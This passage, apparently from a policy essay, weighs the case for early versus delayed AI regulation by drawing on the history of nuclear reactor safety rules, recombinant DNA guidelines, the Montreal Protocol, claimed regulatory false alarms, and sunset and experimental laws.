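If repeal is easy, Congress should act now and correct any mistake later, because waiting gives up a year of protection worth $0.5 billion. Congress should wait if repeal is impossible, since acting now would probably leave it with a useless law it couldn't remove. The last row describes a danger that becomes permanent while Congress waits, for example because a company publishes a model's weights. In that case, even a law that can't be repealed is better than waiting.

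The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out this reasoning in 1974 for wild land, which people can build on later but may never be able to restore. Robert Pindyck later pointed out that environmental policy involves two opposing kinds of irreversibility. A government can't recover the money that industry spends on obeying a rule, which favors waiting, and it can't bring back an extinct species, which favors acting early.

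Waiting has value in this example only because the truth becomes known by the end of the year. If nobody learned anything during that time, Congress would give up a year of protection and gain nothing, which is why Casper and colleagues want laws that produce evidence.

No law is completely permanent, but Winter and Bullock think regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". Dickinson adds that an early law can lock in early designs and push inventors toward fields with fewer rules, whether or not those fields are more useful. But a technology can also get locked in without a restrictive law. Bommasani and colleagues draw this lesson from the early internet, whose initial design choices shaped its later development. In another case, described by Poberejsky and Gex (2024) in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, the US Navy adopted reactors cooled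 by ordinary water for its submarines in the late 1940s. Government subsidies then helped make that design the standard for power stations, although some engineers considered other designs better.

### How much safety rules added to the cost of reactors

American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost about nine times as much, according to IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Between 1971 and 1978 the number of official guides on designing and building reactors rose from 21 to 143. Regulators applied many new requirements to plants already under construction, so crews had to tear out finished work and wait while engineers redesigned it. According to a 1980 study cited by IFP, regulation raised the cost of a plant by 176 per cent between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

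Later increases in nuclear construction costs are harder to attribute to regulation. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72 per cent of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services and the supervision of workers. New rules and bad management both increased those costs. In one survey, building workers were unproductive for three quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials.

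The researchers could separate the causes better for the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around a reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attribute about 30 per cent of the rise to safety checks that interrupted work on site. Roughly another 30 per cent came from redesign, which was partly for safety, and most of the rest came from crews working less well. IFP misreads the first 30 per cent as a share of the rise in the cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1988, but the containment building accounted for only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost.

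Other countries also had safety rules, and their reactor costs did not all rise in the same way. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the costs of 349 reactors. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* uses their data to show that American reactors under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt, while French costs rose more modestly. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that Lovering's team chose data selectively, ignored problems with the French figures and left out interest. The last objection matters because a utility pays interest throughout a regulatory delay, so figures without interest may understate the cost of regulation.

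People also disagree about what France did right. A common answer is that it built the same few designs repeatedly. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that this repetition was a by-product of state ownership, which the United States does not have, and that overregulation better explains American costs. Yet American plants became more expensive even when builders repeated a design. Heikkilä's Finnish thesis, *Regulaatioerojen vaikutukset ydinvoimaloiden rakennuskustannuksiin*, finds that safety features added for European regulators explain much of the extra cost of one Korean design. It also finds that Britain's Hinkley Point C costs far more than a Chinese plant of the same type largely because labour and materials cost more in Britain.

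Safety rules were therefore a major cause of the rise, especially when they changed during construction, but not the only one.

Some of the rules were also overdue. Until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault, nuclear designers had not considered earthquakes. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) examined whether slower licensing improved safety, and found that a reactor whose operating licence took 1 per cent longer to review had 0.4 per cent fewer reportable incidents a month. The average review lengthened from 21 months to 46 after a 1971 court ruling required more environmental analysis. On Benson's figures, an increase of that size would be associated with about 27 per cent fewer incidents. But the incidents were minor, and Benson warns that the data do not prove that longer reviews prevented incidents.

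### Deaths from the fuel burned instead

Restricting nuclear power can kill people if utilities burn coal instead. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) uses estimates of about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from gas and 0.07 from nuclear power. Most of the coal and gas deaths come from air pollution. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. Generating that electricity from coal instead would cause about 225 more deaths a year, and generating it from gas would cause about 22 more.

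Kharecha and Hansen use this method to calculate that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assume that fossil fuels, almost entirely coal, would have replaced all of the nuclear power. The true death rates for coal and gas could be about four times higher or lower than the ones they use.

Winter and Bullock write that regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. That is plausible if lighter rules would have led to many more reactors. Fifty extra reactors running for forty years would have prevented about 450,000 deaths if they had replaced coal, but only about 43,000 if they had replaced gas. Nobody knows how many extra reactors there would have been, or whether lighter rules would have caused another serious accident.

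Larger estimates depend on bolder assumptions. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the United States could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths if the accident at Three Mile Island had not halted the growth of nuclear power. In their scenario, reactors become about three times as powerful and supply 94 per cent of the country's electricity. Such growth would be surprising, because the industry was already cancelling orders before the accident.

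Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate in a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, that the world lost 318 million years of life because countries built fewer reactors after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. They warn against taking the number literally, and they could not count the accidents that the unbuilt reactors might have had. They also find that fossil-fuel companies gave more to American politicians after Chernobyl, and that these donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. Some of what looks like excessive caution may therefore have resulted from lobbying by a competing industry.

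The same paper describes how e could become negative. Countries that stopped building reactors kept their old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and older reactors have more accidents. People who opposed new plants on safety grounds may therefore have increased the risk of accidents at the remaining ones.

Germany is a cleaner test because its government decided to close working reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of their study estimated $12 billion, and the Washington Examiner reported that version's death toll in *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. Despite the considerably lower estimate in the later version,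 the economists still conclude that nobody could justify the closures without greatly overestimating the danger of an accident.

Poor safety can lead to excessive law. The accident at the Soviet Union's flawed Chernobyl reactor led to a clean-up that cost an estimated $68 billion, and it also turned voters against much safer reactors elsewhere. An AI company that opposes every safety law should worry that a rival's accident could bring much harsher rules for the whole industry.

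American officials are still trying to undo some of the nuclear rules. *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the courts, Congress and the president have all recently pushed for changes to licensing. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Energy Innovation Reform Project, July 2026) proposed abolishing the mandatory hearings on new reactors, which Congress first required in 1957. A legislature can repeal such a requirement quickly, but it will take much longer to replace the welders, suppliers and managers who left the industry when American utilities stopped building reactors.

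### Recombinant DNA

Biologists who learned to splice genes in the early 1970s stopped some of their own experiments until they could assess the danger. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains that they agreed to design containment into each experiment and to match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. The most dangerous permitted experiments needed a sealed laboratory known as P4. Scientists also had to use weakened strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

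The guidelines bound only recipients of federal money, so private companies could ignore them. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium on the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then passed its own rules. By the spring of 1977, the Environmental Law Reporter (1977) reported a near consensus that Congress would pass some kind of federal law. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a commission that would license and inspect laboratories. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, the commission could have fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation.

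No bill passed. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills and presented new evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could hardly survive in the human gut, let alone start an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn. Universities disliked federal control but wanted protection from cities like Cambridge. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1978 that Harvard supported one bill that would have overridden local rules, then withdrew its support after an amendment weakened that provision. A committee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a replacement, which congressional staff said contained procedural errors.

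The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how the revision moved the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* recounts how, over the next few years, the NIH exempted more kinds of experiment and left more decisions to local committees. The NIH had begun to loosen its strict precautionary rules within three years of adopting them, without an act of Congress.

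The guidelines did make research harder. Scientists trying to make human insulin in bacteria needed a P4 laboratory if they used natural human genes. A Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to do this, but cloned rat insulin by mistake. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Genentech, a new company in California, built an artificial insulin gene instead, because the guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA. Genentech won the race, so the guidelines changed how the research was done but did not prevent the drug.

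In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes the company's president sampling sewer water to reassure the city. By then people had good evidence that such bacteria were harmless, so the spill was embarrassing rather than frightening.

The NIH guidelines were easy to relax partly because the agency could change them itself and partly because the evidence came quickly. Scientists could feed the bacteria to volunteers or animals and count how many bacteria survived. Kennedy's commission could also have relaxed its rules, but Congress would have had to abolish the commission once it had little left to do. AI agencies can copy the flexible rules, but they have no equally simple experiment for deciding when to relax them.

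### The ozone layer

In 1974 Molina and Rowland reported that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. This danger led the United States to ban most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, but manufacturers resisted wider controls. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the hole when governments agreed, in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

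The Montreal Protocol came early by the standards of environmental treaties, but thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. Some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, so if governments had waited for proof, the damage would have lasted for generations. It would have been irreversible in practice, whereas a company that stopped making CFCs needlessly could have started again.

The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak, but the treaty provided for revising them. It required scientists and engineers to review the evidence at least every four years, and it let member countries tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that bound every member. In 1990 members agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. They also allowed exceptions for uses with no good substitute, such as asthma inhalers.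 Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol had a side effect that took decades to correct. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Governments did not add those chemicals to the treaty until 2016.

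Frontier AI would be harder to govern through four-yearly reviews than CFCs were. Few companies made CFCs, the largest of them expected to sell the substitutes, and anyone with the right instruments could measure whether chlorine in the atmosphere was falling. AI also has few leading developers, but no instrument measures the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so reviewers would often have to rely on disputed tests.

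### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

If governments often restrict technologies that turn out to be safe, a legislator should hesitate before adding another restriction. Hansen and Tickner (2013) examined whether they do in a chapter of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency. They and a colleague had searched the literature and interviewed experts for claims that a government had regulated a risk that was not real. They found 88 claims and judged only four to be false alarms: a 1976 swine flu scare, the sweetener saccharin, the irradiation of food, and a disease of American corn.

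In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists still disagreed about it, and in some, the government had never regulated it. This is useful evidence against citing a long list of scares without checking them.

However, the 88 cases came from critics' complaints rather than a random sample of regulations, so the true error rate of precautionary laws could be higher or lower than four in 88. Cases in which the science was unsettled did not count as false alarms, although some may turn out to be. The test also considered only whether the risk existed. Radiation from a reactor is a real risk, so nuclear regulation would pass even if its costs were ten times its benefits.

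In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It stopped the programme within about ten weeks, after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness. In 1977 Congress required a cancer warning on products with saccharin, because the sweetener had caused tumours in rats. Scientists later found that the tumours arose through a process that does not occur in people, but Congress did not remove the warning until 2000. The warning probably did little harm, which may be one reason nobody hurried to remove it.

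### Laws that expire

A sunset clause should make overregulation easier to undo, because the law's supporters have to win a second vote to keep it, but legislators often renew laws out of habit. The Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents, began in 1957 as a ten-year measure and now runs until 2065.

From 1976 onward, most American states adopted sunset clauses, under which some agencies or licensing boards expired periodically unless the legislature voted to keep them. Texas has abolished about forty agencies since it began sunset reviews in 1977, but many more survived. In *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, Thornton and Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in forty years in which a state had abolished an occupational licence, though many economists consider such licences overused. Licence holders turned up to defend them, with little opposition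 from the customers who paid higher prices.

Scheduled reviews, which leave the law in force while officials reconsider it, have a similar weakness. The Government Accountability Office reported in *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) that reviews required by law usually led to no change. Reviews that agencies chose to conduct led to changes more often, probably because officials picked rules they already suspected were faulty. The Montreal Protocol's reviews did better because they gave new measurements to people who could act on them.

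Sunset clauses can also end a law that people still want. Since 2007 the US government had required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists, who might steal their chemicals or release them over a city. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme. One senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired a few days later. About 3,200 plants no longer had to follow its rules, and two years later the programme had still not been restored. A law against a disaster that has never happened is especially likely to lapse this way, because few voters will notice that it has gone.

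With the invented figures from earlier, keeping the law for a year wastes $2 billion if the technology is harmless. Letting it lapse for a year loses an average of $8 billion, net of the law's cost, if the technology is dangerous. If legislators can't be relied on to vote on whether to keep the law, automatic expiry is the better default only when the technology has a more than 80 per cent chance of being harmless.

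An experimental law goes further than a sunset clause because the government collects evidence on whether the law worked before anyone decides to keep it. For seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre, then stopped and held a referendum. Traffic had fallen by about a fifth, many opponents changed their minds, and the charge returned permanently the next year. The experiment succeeded because traffic is easy to measure. If a city tried an AI safety law for seven months and no catastrophe occurred, it would learn almost nothing about whether the law had prevented one.

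Legislators could still experiment with the parts of an AI law whose effects they can see. They could check, for example, whether auditors find faults that companies missed or whether a reporting rule produces useful reports. For a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe, they could keep the sunset clause but avoid an accidental lapse by committing to vote on renewal before the restriction expires. Congress has sometimes committed to vote on trade agreements by a fixed deadline, with no amendments and no way for one senator to block the vote. The same commitment would have ensured a vote on the chemical plant programme before it expired.
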